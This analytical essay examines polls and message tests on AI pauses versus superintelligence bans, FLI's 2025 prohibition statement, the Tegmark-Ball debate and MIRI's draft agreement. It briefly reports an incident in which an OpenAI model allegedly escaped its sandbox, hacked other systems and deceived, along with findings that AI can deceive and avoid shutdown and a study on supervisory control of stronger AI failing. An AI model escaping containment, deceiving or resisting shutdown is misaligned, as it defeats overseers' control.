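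Short forecasts are a reason to act urgently but don't justify a narrower target. If superintelligence may be only two advances away, permitting the next one is risky. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years off and wanted to stop all frontier development, and MIRI drew the same conclusion from somewhat longer forecasts. A ban on superintelligence alone makes more sense to someone who believes that labs can keep improving AI for a while without reaching it.

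*AI 2027*, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others, appeared in April 2025, after ControlAI and Aguirre had published their plans. It therefore probably did more to spread the idea than to start it. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-author Thomas Larsen joined a call to slow the path to superintelligence so that it takes perhaps a decade or so. Larsen had already supported a regulatory pause in the 2023 debate, before the scenario was published.

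MIRI said it also turned to governments because the public had taken the danger more seriously than it expected. Yudkowsky's essay was the most visited page on TIME's website for a week. Public opinion could also have influenced the choice of target. Campaign for AI Safety (2023) reported that by October 2023, ControlAI and the pollster YouGov had asked people in Britain about a global ban on AI smarter than humans, and 60% supported one.

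## What polls and message tests found about pauses and bans

An opinion poll measures how many people hold a view. A message test compares how different wordings or arguments change people's views or their willingness to act. If 60% of people in a poll support a ban on superintelligence, campaigners learn that it is popular, but not whether a pause would have been more popular.

To find that out, a researcher could randomly split a sample into groups and show each group a different demand. FLI changed both the target of the restraint and the condition for ending it, so separating the effects of the two changes would take four versions: a six-month halt at the current frontier, a halt there until AI is shown to be safe, and the same two restraints applied to superintelligence. Ideally the researcher would also record whether people later signed a petition or wrote to a politician, since agreeing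 with a survey question takes little effort. The published polls and tests cover only parts of this comparison.

### Polls on a pause

In early April 2023, days after FLI's letter came out, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults about "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". It first told them that more than 1,000 technology leaders had called for a pause because they feared "profound risks to society and humanity". Of the respondents, 69% supported the pause and 13% opposed it.

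Because that question gave only one side of the argument, YouGov asked again between 7 and 11 April, giving each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three wordings at random.

| Wording | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 57% | 22% |
| With the signatories' fears, as before | 61% | 19% |
| With the signatories' fears and the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |

YouGov concluded that wording had little effect. The largest gap between groups was four points, but with only about 330 people in each group, any gap under about seven points could have been due to chance. Support under the original wording had fallen eight points since the first poll. The second poll was limited to citizens, asked about human extinction before the pause instead of after it, and took place when the letter was no longer fresh news. Any of these differences may have mattered more than the wording.

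All three versions specified a six-month pause but not which systems it would cover. The experiment therefore compared arguments for and against the pause but did not vary its terms.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with roots in effective altruism, repeated the question later that month with 2,444 American adults and weighted their answers to match the population. It told respondents that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter and briefly described the opposing view. Support was 51%, with 25% opposed, 20% neutral and 4% unsure. Rethink Priorities suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower support. But YouGov's balanced version found 60% support. If that figure is accurate, wording can't be the whole explanation, and the samples may have differed too.

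YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters from 18 to 21 July 2023 for the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for regulation of extreme AI risks. Voters supported "a legally enforced pause on advanced artificial intelligence research" by 49% to 25%, according to *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue that the research group AI Impacts kept updating until 2024. The AI Policy Institute reported that Republicans supported the pause by two to one.

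This pause had no stated length and was less popular than YouGov's six-month pause. People may prefer a deadline, but the question also introduced legal enforcement and covered research as a whole. In the same survey, 72% wanted to slow down the development and deployment of AI, and 62% agreed it would be good if progress stopped or slowed significantly. Many people who liked the idea of slower progress evidently did not support a law to pause research.

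By 2025 a pollster was asking about a pause on AI much closer to superintelligence. Between 30 July and 4 August, the survey company Verasight polled 1,509 American adults at its own expense about a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks "until stronger regulations are in place". According to Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% were in favour and 16% against. Verasight began the question by saying that some experts had proposed the idea and mentioned no opponents, which may have raised support. The poll took place less than three months before FLI called for a prohibition on a similar kind of AI.

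### Polls on preventing superintelligence

The AI Policy Institute asked about superintelligence in another YouGov survey, of 1,118 voters, from 2 to 6 September 2023. The survey's best-known result is that 63% wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI. The institute's press release, *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, omitted that result and led with legal liability, political advertisements and access to AI models.

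YouGov conducted a British poll for ControlAI on 18 and 19 October 2023. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (ControlAI, 2023) reports that 60% thought public policy should prevent AI from gaining superhuman capabilities, and 60% supported an international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI. Slightly fewer, 57%, supported slowing the increase in AI capabilities, while 24% opposed it. ControlAI's announcement gives neither the sample size nor the share who opposed the treaty, so readers can't compare the margin of support for the treaty with the margin for slowing AI.

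On another question in the British poll, however, support rose to 74% when the goal was to prevent AI from *rapidly* acquiring superhuman abilities. This milder goal was unsurprisingly more popular, since people who object only to the speed can agree with it, as can people who never want superhuman AI at all.

A 2023 survey by the Sentience Institute, an American organisation that studies attitudes to AI and other possible minds, found 69% support for a six-month pause on AI development. In the same survey, 63% supported a ban on AGI smarter than humans, and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems. The pause was slightly more popular than either ban, although it would have stopped a wider range of work while it lasted.

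Support was much lower for a ban on AI research in general. On 19 March 2023, just before FLI's letter, the pollster Public First asked 2,052 Americans about "banning new research into AI", and 24% thought it was a good idea while 48% thought it was a bad one. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reviewed that year's surveys and concluded that most people supported a pause on some AI development "but not a ban on AI". Campaigners who wanted a ban in 2023 therefore had good reason to target superintelligence rather than all AI research, but these results gave them no reason to prefer a ban to a pause.

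### Sponsors, agreement and unfamiliar terms

Several of these sponsors wanted a particular answer. The AI Policy Institute says it aims to "both gauge and shape public opinion" and to press lawmakers to act. ControlAI was already campaigning against superintelligence. AI Impacts warned that some organisations, including Rethink Priorities, may decide whether to publish a survey after seeing its results. A sponsor can also choose favourable wording or put questions about danger before questions about policy.

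The pause results do not look inflated, however. Rethink Priorities and the AI Policy Institute found 51% and 49% support, less than the 56% to 69% found by YouGov and Verasight, which had no obvious stake in the policy. The figures on preventing superintelligence are harder to check this way because campaigners commissioned two of the main polls. The Sentience Institute's figure of 63% is somewhat reassuring, though the institute has its own interest in how people treat AI.

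Agreement bias is the tendency to say yes to whatever a survey proposes. In the Sentience Institute's survey, 71% supported government regulation that slows AI development, but 37% said yes when asked if they opposed it. Consistent answers could not have added up to 108%. The same survey found about 70% support for bans on robot-human hybrids, AI-enhanced humans and sentient AI. Respondents may have disliked all of these, but some were probably agreeing to ban anything that sounded strange.

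The bias makes comparing support for a pause and a ban less reliable if one question asks people to agree and the other makes them choose between options. It matters less when both questions have the same form, although people may still agree automatically more often when the target sounds strange than when it is familiar.

Many respondents also had little idea what the terms meant. The Sentience Institute deliberately left AGI and superintelligence undefined, and the median respondent expected AGI in two years and superintelligence in five. AI Impacts noted that the median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 1% in one survey and 15% in another, apparently because the questions were framed differently. Rethink Priorities warned that some answers might be "pseudo-opinions", formed on the spot because a pollster asked.

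People who hold such opinions may not act on them. In the Rethink Priorities survey, 72% of respondents worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and only 4% named it as the most likely cause of human extinction. Rethink Priorities thought more extreme positions might have little mass appeal, but that campaigning could change this.

### FLI's poll of autumn 2025

Shortly before FLI released the superintelligence statement, it commissioned a poll from Bryson Gillette. The pollster surveyed 2,000 American adults online from 29 September to 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Respondents read descriptions of two kinds of AI. "Expert-level" AI would perform as well as skilled experts across a wide range of tasks and pursue complex goals independently. "Superhuman" AI would significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

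The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% opposed developing superhuman AI, either permanently or until it is proven safe and controllable. That total includes the 30% who, according to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), wanted nobody ever to develop it. The remaining group, about 34%, would allow it once it was proven safe.

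| Share of adults who said | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is safe and controllable | 40% | about 34% |
| Total | 57% | 64% |

In a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI development until safety is proven. A prohibition on superhuman AI therefore seems to have been exactly as popular as a pause, so the poll doesn't support the claim that a ban polls better.

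The equal figures also don't prove that the two demands are equally popular, because the questions worked differently. On superhuman AI, each person had to choose a single position. The pause was one of several approaches that people rated separately, and they could support as many as they liked. Some 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development, and about as many supported regulation like that for medicines, so many people must have backed more than one approach. Proposals win support more easily on such questions, so the pause might have done worse in a direct choice.

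This format also makes it easy to give contradictory answers. Among people who worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development and at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

The two 64% figures also reflect similar positions, since a ban with a condition for lifting it is nearly the same as a conditional pause. Only the 30% who said "never" clearly wanted something stricter than a pause. Fortune (2025) reasonably described the poll as showing that the public generally agreed with a "moratorium".

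The comparison between expert-level and superhuman AI is more useful, since the same people chose from similar positions about each. Total support for a restriction was seven points higher for superhuman AI, and the share who said "never" was 13 points higher. This is the best evidence in the poll that naming superintelligence makes a restriction more popular. It concerns only the target, because respondents could choose a conditional or permanent restriction in both cases. FLI did not ask about a halt with an end date, so its poll cannot show whether dropping the six-month term gained or lost support.

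Even the seven points may be partly due to the descriptions respondents read. These said that critics warned of "significant risks" from expert-level AI but "extreme risks" from superhuman AI. The description of superhuman AI added that many researchers think it could follow expert-level AI within months or weeks. The descriptions summarize the debate fairly, but they were bound to make superhuman AI seem more alarming.

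Among people who scored highly on a quiz about current AI, 72% wanted no superhuman AI, or none until it was safe, compared with 49% of people with low scores. The quiz gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid shutdown, so people who thought AI more dangerous had an advantage. This weakens any argument FLI could make from the result that support is more than ignorance. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

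The table puts FLI's results beside the two 2023 surveys that included both kinds of proposal.

| Survey | Slowing or pausing | Preventing or banning |
|---|---|---|
| Sentience Institute, United States, 2023 | 69%: six-month pause on AI development | 63%: ban on AGI smarter than humans |
| ControlAI, Britain, 2023 | 57%: slow the increase in AI capabilities | 60%: treaty banning smarter-than-human AI |
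| Future of Life Institute, United States, 2025 | 64%: pause on advanced AI until proven safe | 64%: no superhuman AI until proven safe, or ever |

Support for a ban was six points lower than support for a pause in one survey, three points higher in another and equal in the third. These differences are too small and inconsistent to show that either demand is more popular, especially as the questions covered different restrictions.

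At the launch, FLI claimed more than its data showed. In the press release by Hardin, Max Tegmark said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5% who wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, so his 95% included people who were unsure and about 11% who were content for companies to develop it through normal business processes. FLI also said the poll was, to its knowledge, the first large public survey of American attitudes to this kind of AI. But in 2018 the research group GovAI had asked 2,000 Americans about AI that outperforms the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks, and found that 31% supported developing it and 27% opposed it.

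### Standards as a third option

Most of these polls asked whether people supported a restriction without making them choose between it and an alternative. In an online survey on 10 and 11 June 2026, the AI Policy Institute instead asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies or say they were unsure. The margin of error was 4.2 points. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78% to 8%. Standards also beat a ban by 66% to 21%, but the ban beat no regulation by 63% to 17%.

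Support for the same ban thus fell from 63% when the alternative was no regulation to 21% when the alternative was standards. At least 42% of voters must have preferred the ban to no regulation but not to standards. Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, from 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules to 38% when the alternative included safety rules.

The AI Policy Institute's summary misleadingly calls the AI policy an "outright ban". The full questionnaire, *AI Toplines* (2026), labels the option "Ban", but the policy would make it illegal only "for the time being" to build AI more powerful than existing systems. Developers could go ahead once research had proved that stronger systems would be safe. This is a conditional pause at the current frontier, much like PauseAI's demand.

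The 21% therefore suggests weak support for a broad conditional pause, but it is weaker evidence about FLI's narrower prohibition. The closest item to that prohibition in the same survey was a statement that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate that they can control it. 82% agreed and 8% disagreed. Part of the gap may come from the narrower target, but this item measured only agreement, without offering a competing policy. Support might have been much lower if voters could have chosen standards instead.

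The survey suggests why a ban can look so popular in polls. People who want the government to do something about AI will support almost any restriction if the only alternative seems to be doing nothing. They may stop supporting the ban in a legislature or an election, where a milder rule is usually available.

### Message tests

The earliest message test came in April 2023, soon after FLI's letter. The Existential Risk Observatory asked 300 Americans, in groups of 50, whether labs should pause training beyond GPT-4 for at least six months. They then read or watched a news item about the danger from AI and answered again. On average, the share saying yes rose from 24% to 39%, and the share supporting a government moratorium if the labs did not pause quickly rose from 22% to 35%.

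The starting figure of 24% is much lower than YouGov's results from the same month. Participants could answer "maybe", and 37% did. The wording and samples also differed, but some of the support in other polls was probably tentative. When YouGov asked about a six-month pause again that June, 30% supported it strongly and 26% somewhat.

54% of participants supported a lab pause after CNN's interview with Stuart Russell or a CNBC item in which Gary Marcus argued for a six-month pause, but support fell after the Fox News items. Each group had only 50 people, so 54% is 27 people and the margin of error is about 14 points. The study also had no control group, and some participants may have changed their answers because they could tell what the researchers hoped for. One commenter objected that participants on Prolific, the recruitment site, are more liberal and educated than the public. The Existential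 Risk Observatory replied that a small sample is enough to detect large changes, and welcomed larger studies.

The study offers weak evidence about how people respond to stronger demands. Yudkowsky's essay in TIME, which called for an indefinite shutdown, and the CNN interview each raised people's stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause by 1.5 points on a ten-point scale, and no other item raised it more. The essay's harsher message did not put people off voting, but this measure does not show how they would vote. The study gave participants no way to express support for a permanent or conditional ban.

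*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which dangers would move people to act. The study surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, using 18 short messages on six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time choosing the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. This method, maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating every message highly.

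Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that people avoid thinking about their own death and respond better to harms they can connect with their own lives. They single out the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a message that may make people defensive, though they concede having no direct experimental evidence that this mechanism applies to AI.

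The scores are relative, so a theme could come last and still persuade some people. With only three messages per theme, one bad message can lower a theme's average, as happened with mental health. More importantly, the test compared reasons to worry about AI, not policies. A campaigner could argue for a superintelligence ban by talking about jobs, or for a six-month pause by talking about extinction. If the results hold, they are a problem for any campaign that relies mainly on warnings of extinction, whatever policy it supports.

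The research firm Engagious found a way to make messages about catastrophic risk more convincing. On 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, it held dial tests, in which people turn a dial to register their reactions as they listen, with groups of conservative and liberal men and women. In the first round, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which worked fairly well on liberals but not on conservatives.

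For the second round, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the story made future dangers seem real to people who had dismissed them as scaremongering.

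That is plausible, but Engagious changed other parts of the script too, and different people may have reacted differently. The firm did not report a sponsor or the number of participants. The script ended with specific rules, such as government testing of AI systems, a compulsory "kill switch" and export controls on chips, but it did not propose a pause or a ban. In the first round, participants supported the rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Engagious also found that conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which may be a problem for a demand as broad as FLI's.

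### Whether testing shaped FLI's demand

Most of these studies came too late to have caused FLI's change. Trippenbach and colleagues finished their fieldwork the day before FLI released its statement and published their results in November, and the dial tests came the following year. Only the 2023 before-and-after study was early enough, and its questions were about the six-month pause that FLI later abandoned.

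FLI's own poll ended less than three weeks before the launch. By then the organisers had presumably settled the text and begun collecting signatures. Neither FLI's summary of the poll nor Bryson Gillette's full report mentions an experiment with the statement's wording. No published record has turned up showing that, before the launch, FLI or its allies compared "prohibition" with "pause", or an open-ended restraint with one of fixed length. They may have done so privately, since campaigns often keep such research to themselves. But advocates can also choose their words by argument alone, as Holly Elmore did when she defended "pause".

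Polls could still have influenced FLI in a weaker way. By 2025, published polls had shown that about 60% of people in the United States and Britain supported preventing superintelligence, so FLI could expect a prohibition to be popular. But it could expect the same of a pause, so the polls alone would have given it little reason to switch.

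## The October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence

FLI released its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025. It asks for a ban on developing superintelligence that is "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Scientists must broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably", and the public must strongly support it.

One Future of Life Institute web page dates the statement to 22 September, a month too early. The date may be a mistake, but if FLI had settled the wording by then, it did so before its poll began on 29 September.

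More than 800 people had signed at the launch, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025). By the end of October there were almost 65,000 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. In June 2026 the count was 134,015, more than four times the total for the 2023 letter. The comparison is rough, though. Someone who shared the statement on the Effective Altruism Forum noticed that people could also sign through the campaigning website Ekō, which seemed to check names less carefully, and thought the institute was adding those signatures to its total.

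The signatories were an unusual mixture. They included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Prince Harry and an adviser to the Pope. The people running American AI policy were less receptive. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* noted that the White House science adviser had recently dismissed "existential risk" from AI, and that its AI czar, David Sacks, had accused an Anthropic executive of fear-mongering. (FLI gives money to Transformer's publisher.)

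### What the wording requires

The words "not lifted before" make scientific agreement and public consent necessary for lifting the prohibition, but they do not oblige a government to lift it once it has both. In Hardin's press release, which is looser, the prohibition lasts "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable" and has public buy-in, which suggests that it would end at that point. Hardin also makes safety itself the test, while the statement relies on scientists' agreement about safety, and they could be wrong.

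They must also agree that superintelligence "will be done" safely, not just that it could be. If researchers found a safe method but expected some developers to skip it, the condition would not be met. On this reading, the condition depends on what companies and governments do as well as on the state of the science, so it is harder to meet than one about the science alone.

Hardin's definition of superintelligence is also looser. It replaces "essentially all" cognitive tasks with "most" and drops "significantly". An AI that narrowly beat everyone at mathematics, programming, law and most other mental work, but could not manage a long project by itself, might count as superintelligence under the press release but not under the statement.

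FLI did not specify a start date, a measurable threshold, who would enforce the prohibition, or who would judge whether there was consensus, so two people could sign the statement with very different laws in mind. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz interpreted it as forbidding any action with a substantial chance of being the proximate cause of superintelligence. He signed it and did not consider it a call to pause. He expected any reasonable version to hardly affect AI development for the next few years, since even the statement's loudest critics did not think superintelligence would arrive that soon.

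That is a good answer to those critics, who would lose little from the ban if their own forecasts were right. But the ban could still be strict in practice. Under Mowshowitz's reading, whether it covers a training run depends on how likely the run is to produce superintelligence, so a regulator who thought superintelligence was close would have to stop the largest runs at once.

### How FLI and the signatories explained it

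FLI wanted to distinguish this demand from a slowdown. Hardin wrote that the signatories were calling for controllable tools for particular problems, in health or education for example, "rather than slowing down AI development". A ban on superintelligence would not slow work on a tool that only predicts how proteins fold, but if it worked, it would presumably slow the development of the leading labs' general-purpose models, which are both their main products and their most likely route to superintelligence.

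Stuart Russell's remark that this was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" makes most sense if developers can eventually meet the safety condition. Signatories disagreed about whether they can. Bengio wrote about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", which he thought required working out how to design systems incapable of harming people. But the actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "by definition" a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists can never truthfully agree that it is safe. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called creating it immoral and completely unnecessary. The statement's wording allowed Bengio to sign it as a safety requirement and Fry and Moore to sign it as something close to a permanent ban.

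Max Tegmark said FLI had been vague on purpose. In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a podcast debate from November 2025, he called the vagueness "not a bug, but a feature". He gave the example of child pornography, where people first agreed that there should be some kind of ban. In his account, this created the political will for experts to settle who counts as a child and what counts as pornography. He hoped the statement would do the same for superintelligence.

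Agreeing on an aim before drafting a law is reasonable. But lawmakers who banned child pornography could check their definition against existing material, which nobody can do with superintelligence because it does not exist. The legal limit would have to be well below superintelligence, and signatories might not agree on how far below.

Tegmark also wanted to make a split among people concerned about AI safety more visible. People in his Camp A want to "race to superintelligence safely". They believe that somebody will build it anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should get there first. Camp B does not want to race. He thought Camp A tended to favour voluntary commitments by companies, while Camp B favoured binding standards like those for medicines. People from both camps had signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 warning about extinction,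 including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Tegmark said he had offered the 2025 statement to the chief executives of all the American frontier labs, and none signed.

He did not think a person's employer determined which camp they were in. Someone at a leading company had told him they would sign if they were not worried about their career, so he invited employees to make their signatures conditional on, say, five or ten colleagues signing too. Some researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed anyway, according to the Future of Life Institute.

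The executives' refusal fits Tegmark's theory, but not signing is weak evidence that someone wants a race. A person might refuse because the text is too vague or because it permits AGI. People who would continue for now and stop at a certain point also do not fit neatly into either camp. After one effective altruist complained that most of the movement was in Camp A, another cited a tiny poll of 39 users of the movement's forum. In it, 13% wanted nobody ever to build AGI, 26% wanted some kind of pause now, and 21% wanted a pause if a particular event or threshold was reached.

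### Whether the condition would create a monopoly

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, called the statement counterproductive. He argued that any version precise enough to carry out "would not feel nice to sign". In his view, somebody would build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless the whole world coordinated, and that coordination would create an organisation with essentially unchecked power. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

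Scott Alexander replied that it is useful for people to declare what they value before they have a plan, because they then know how many others agree. He doubted that enforcement would take the form Ball imagined, and asked why even that would be worse than doing nothing. Ball accepted that a comparison with the abolition of slavery made some sense. He said he would have kept quiet if FLI had written that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The phrase "until proven safe" worried him because he did not see how existing research could continue under such a rule.

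This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who had assumed that FLI added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz also thought it was a compromise, and suspected that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban after all.

Ball's argument in the debate with Tegmark helps explain his preference. He said that researchers cannot establish by speculation whether a superintelligence is safe. They have to build at least large parts of it and test them in a confined setting. Under a ban, he argued, only a specially authorised group could do this, and he thought it might be a global cartel run by governments. That group would have a monopoly on the most powerful technology in the world. A permanent ban would need no such group, because nobody would be trying to show that it can end.

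This is a strong objection to the condition, though "until proven safe" is Ball's phrase and is stricter than FLI's. Mowshowitz thinks nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that developers can only reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. Another commentator pointed out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without giving anybody unchecked power. Researchers can also learn a good deal from weaker models, but they would still have to guess how a much stronger system will behave. Testing that guess would require permission to build something close to superintelligence.

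Tegmark answered Ball differently, saying that a law need not define superintelligence. It could instead require companies to persuade independent experts with no financial stake that their systems would not cause certain harms, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons or overthrowing the government. He again compared this to drug approval, and also to a rule that a company may not start building a nuclear reactor until it has calculated that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years.

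The reactor is a better comparison than the drug because drug regulators test a product that already exists, as Albergotti pointed out to Tegmark in 2023. Engineers can calculate a reactor's risk before building it because they understand how reactors fail. Nobody can do this for a new AI model, which is why Scher and colleagues propose limiting computing power instead of capabilities.

Tegmark's licensing scheme also differs from the statement he was defending. It would cover any powerful AI and let a panel of experts decide, so it would require neither a broad consensus nor public consent. At one point he said he would be happy to start with one light requirement. Before launching a system, a company would have to make a good quantitative case that the system would not overthrow the American government. The statement applies earlier, because it prohibits development. Ball correctly observed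 at the end that Tegmark had spent little time defending the statement itself.

Ball also had two objections to licensing. First, he said regulators rarely ask anyone to prove a negative. Aviation regulators check that a plane's parts meet technical standards rather than demanding proof that it will never crash, and nobody has an equivalent list of standards for a general-purpose AI. Second, he expected the licensing standards to spread from catastrophe to everything else. He imagined a future model, GPT-7, that was helpful and well behaved but displaced some workers. He thought none of the nine Supreme Court justices would say it would take over the world, if that were the only question before them, but a board that included unions and other interested parties might block it to protect jobs.

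Tegmark agreed that the danger Ball described was real, but replied that whether to have standards and what to put in them are separate questions. Many people, however, had signed the statement for reasons that had nothing to do with a takeover. Tegmark said Mullen was worried about losing control, Bannon about workers depending on handouts, and the faith leaders about human dignity. If they all got a say in the standards, Ball's prediction could easily come true.

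Ball would rather let standards develop over a decade or more, with companies liable for harm in the meantime. He conceded that liability fails when the damage is larger than a company could pay. Tegmark objected that if everyone was dead, there would be no one left to compensate.

Much of this disagreement is about probability. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90% if companies could keep releasing systems without approval. He cited a paper he had written with three MIT students about the most popular proposal for controlling superintelligence, using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones. By his account, the proposal failed 92% of the time even under their most optimistic assumptions. Ball put the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01%. He most feared tyranny, in which a small group controls the technology and most people have little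 power over their lives, and he thought licensing made this more likely.

A rough calculation shows how much their estimates matter. Let p be the chance of a takeover without a ban, r the share of that risk that a ban would remove, and q the amount by which the ban raises the chance of a lasting tyranny. If a tyranny is as bad as a takeover, and nothing else counts, the ban is worth having when

p × r > q.

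Suppose a ban would remove half the risk, so r = 0.5. Using Tegmark's 90% estimate of the risk, the ban is worthwhile unless it makes tyranny more likely by at least 45 percentage points, whereas with Ball's 0.01%, an increase of 0.005 percentage points is enough to reject it. Two people could therefore agree about how a world AI authority would behave and still disagree about whether to create one, because they estimate the risk differently.

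### Whether the limit should be AGI

One signatory thought FLI should have called for a ban on AGI rather than superintelligence. The signatory saw no way to be sure that a line of research would lead to AGI but not to superintelligence. A developer with an AI equal to a tireless human worker could make it superhuman by running it on faster chips or making many copies.

Another reader replied that the statement was meant to establish that building superintelligence under current conditions would be bad, and that there was not yet enough agreement to stop AGI as well. This may be right politically, but it does not address the technical objection. If the step from AGI to superintelligence takes only a few months, a government that waits for AGI before acting may be too late.

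Scher and colleagues accept the technical objection, so they want to stop before an AGI can automate AI research. They think such a system could lead to much stronger AI within months or a few years, and they cite experts whose median dates for this automation ranged from 2028 to 2033.

Ball thought that, in practice, a ban on superintelligence would permit GPT-6 and forbid GPT-7 because somebody had decided that GPT-7 was too frightening. He expected that by about 2030 there would be a system that had largely solved mathematics, sped up AI research and wrote better code than any person, without threatening to take over the world. A ban on AGI would forbid that system too. Supporters of an AGI ban therefore have to argue that the extra safety is worth giving up such a system, at least for a while, and those who would ban only superintelligence have to explain how governments would know when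 to stop.

### A developer declares its system safe

Suppose a country has enacted FLI's statement word for word. A developer then announces that it can build a superintelligence safely and asks the government to lift the ban. Its evidence is that a new training method has worked on every weaker model so far.

The government first has to decide who counts as a scientist. It could ask people who build advanced AI, but most of them work for companies that would profit if the prohibition were lifted. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Tegmark would exclude anyone with money at stake, which would rule out nearly all of them. Independent safety researchers have less to gain, but many chose the field because they already thought AI was dangerous. Including scientists from other fields would broaden the consensus, but a chemist, for example, has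 little basis for judging an AI training method.

Governments also need to know what they have to agree on. Even if they all think the method will probably work, they may disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at top AI conferences. In it, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

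| What the government takes "consensus" to mean | Would the 2023 survey have met it? |
|---|---|
| More than half put the risk below 10% | Yes |
| At least 90% put the risk below 10% | No |
| At least 90% put the risk below one in 10,000 | Almost certainly not |

On the loosest reading, AI researchers had met the condition two years before FLI wrote it, even though nobody knew then how to control a superintelligence. The survey had no question about any particular developer's plan, so a court might not accept it. But it shows that the percentage of scientists required and the level of risk allowed could matter more than anything the developer has discovered. The drawback of a strict rule is that a small minority could keep the ban in place whatever the evidence.

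It is similarly unclear who counts as the public and how to measure its support. A superintelligence built in one country would affect everyone, so there is a case for asking the whole world, but no institution exists to hold a worldwide vote. A government could hold a referendum, leave the decision to elected representatives or commission a poll. FLI seems to regard polls as relevant. Aguirre said in the press release that AI developers had not asked humanity whether superintelligence was acceptable, and then added, "We did", though FLI had polled only American adults. In that poll, 30% wanted nobody ever to build superhuman AI, so a government that required over 70% support would have to change some of their minds.

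The developer might also satisfy the scientists and still lose the vote. Its safety case might reassure Mullen, but it would not help with voters who share Bannon's concern about jobs or Moore's view that creating such a machine is immoral.

One of Mowshowitz's readers complained that no technology had ever met both conditions, because everything from the printing press to the mobile phone caused a moral panic. The reader suspected that the conditions were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever, a fear Matthew Barnett also had about open-ended moratoria. The historical claim is too strong, since most people can strongly support a technology while others panic about it. People showed their support for mobile phones by buying them, and those who disliked phones could do without one. People could not opt out of a superintelligence that had escaped control, so it is more reasonable to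 ask them beforehand. But the reader is right that governments did not usually make new technologies wait for such approval.

If the government says yes, the ban ends for every developer, because FLI wrote about lifting the prohibition, not about licensing one project. The scientists may have trusted this developer and its method, but a more careless rival could then build a superintelligence too. A sensible law would probably replace the ban with licences for particular projects, and somebody would have to issue them.

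### MIRI's draft agreement

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues quoted FLI's statement and set out what such a prohibition "could look like in practice". Their draft supplies most of what FLI had left out.

| | FLI's statement | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | Superintelligence | 10^24 FLOP for new models, 10^23 for further training of existing ones |
| Who is bound | Not stated | Member states and everyone in their jurisdiction |
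| Start | Not stated | When the agreement enters into force, with 120 days to register large chip clusters |
| Enforcement | Not stated | Inspections, sanctions and, as a last resort, force |
| End | Not before scientific consensus and public buy-in | No end date |
| Who can change it | Not stated | The United States and China, by consensus |

The draft keeps the definition of superintelligence from the treaty that accompanied Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that treaty's presumption about anyone who breaks the training limits. An inspector therefore never has to decide whether a model is superintelligent.

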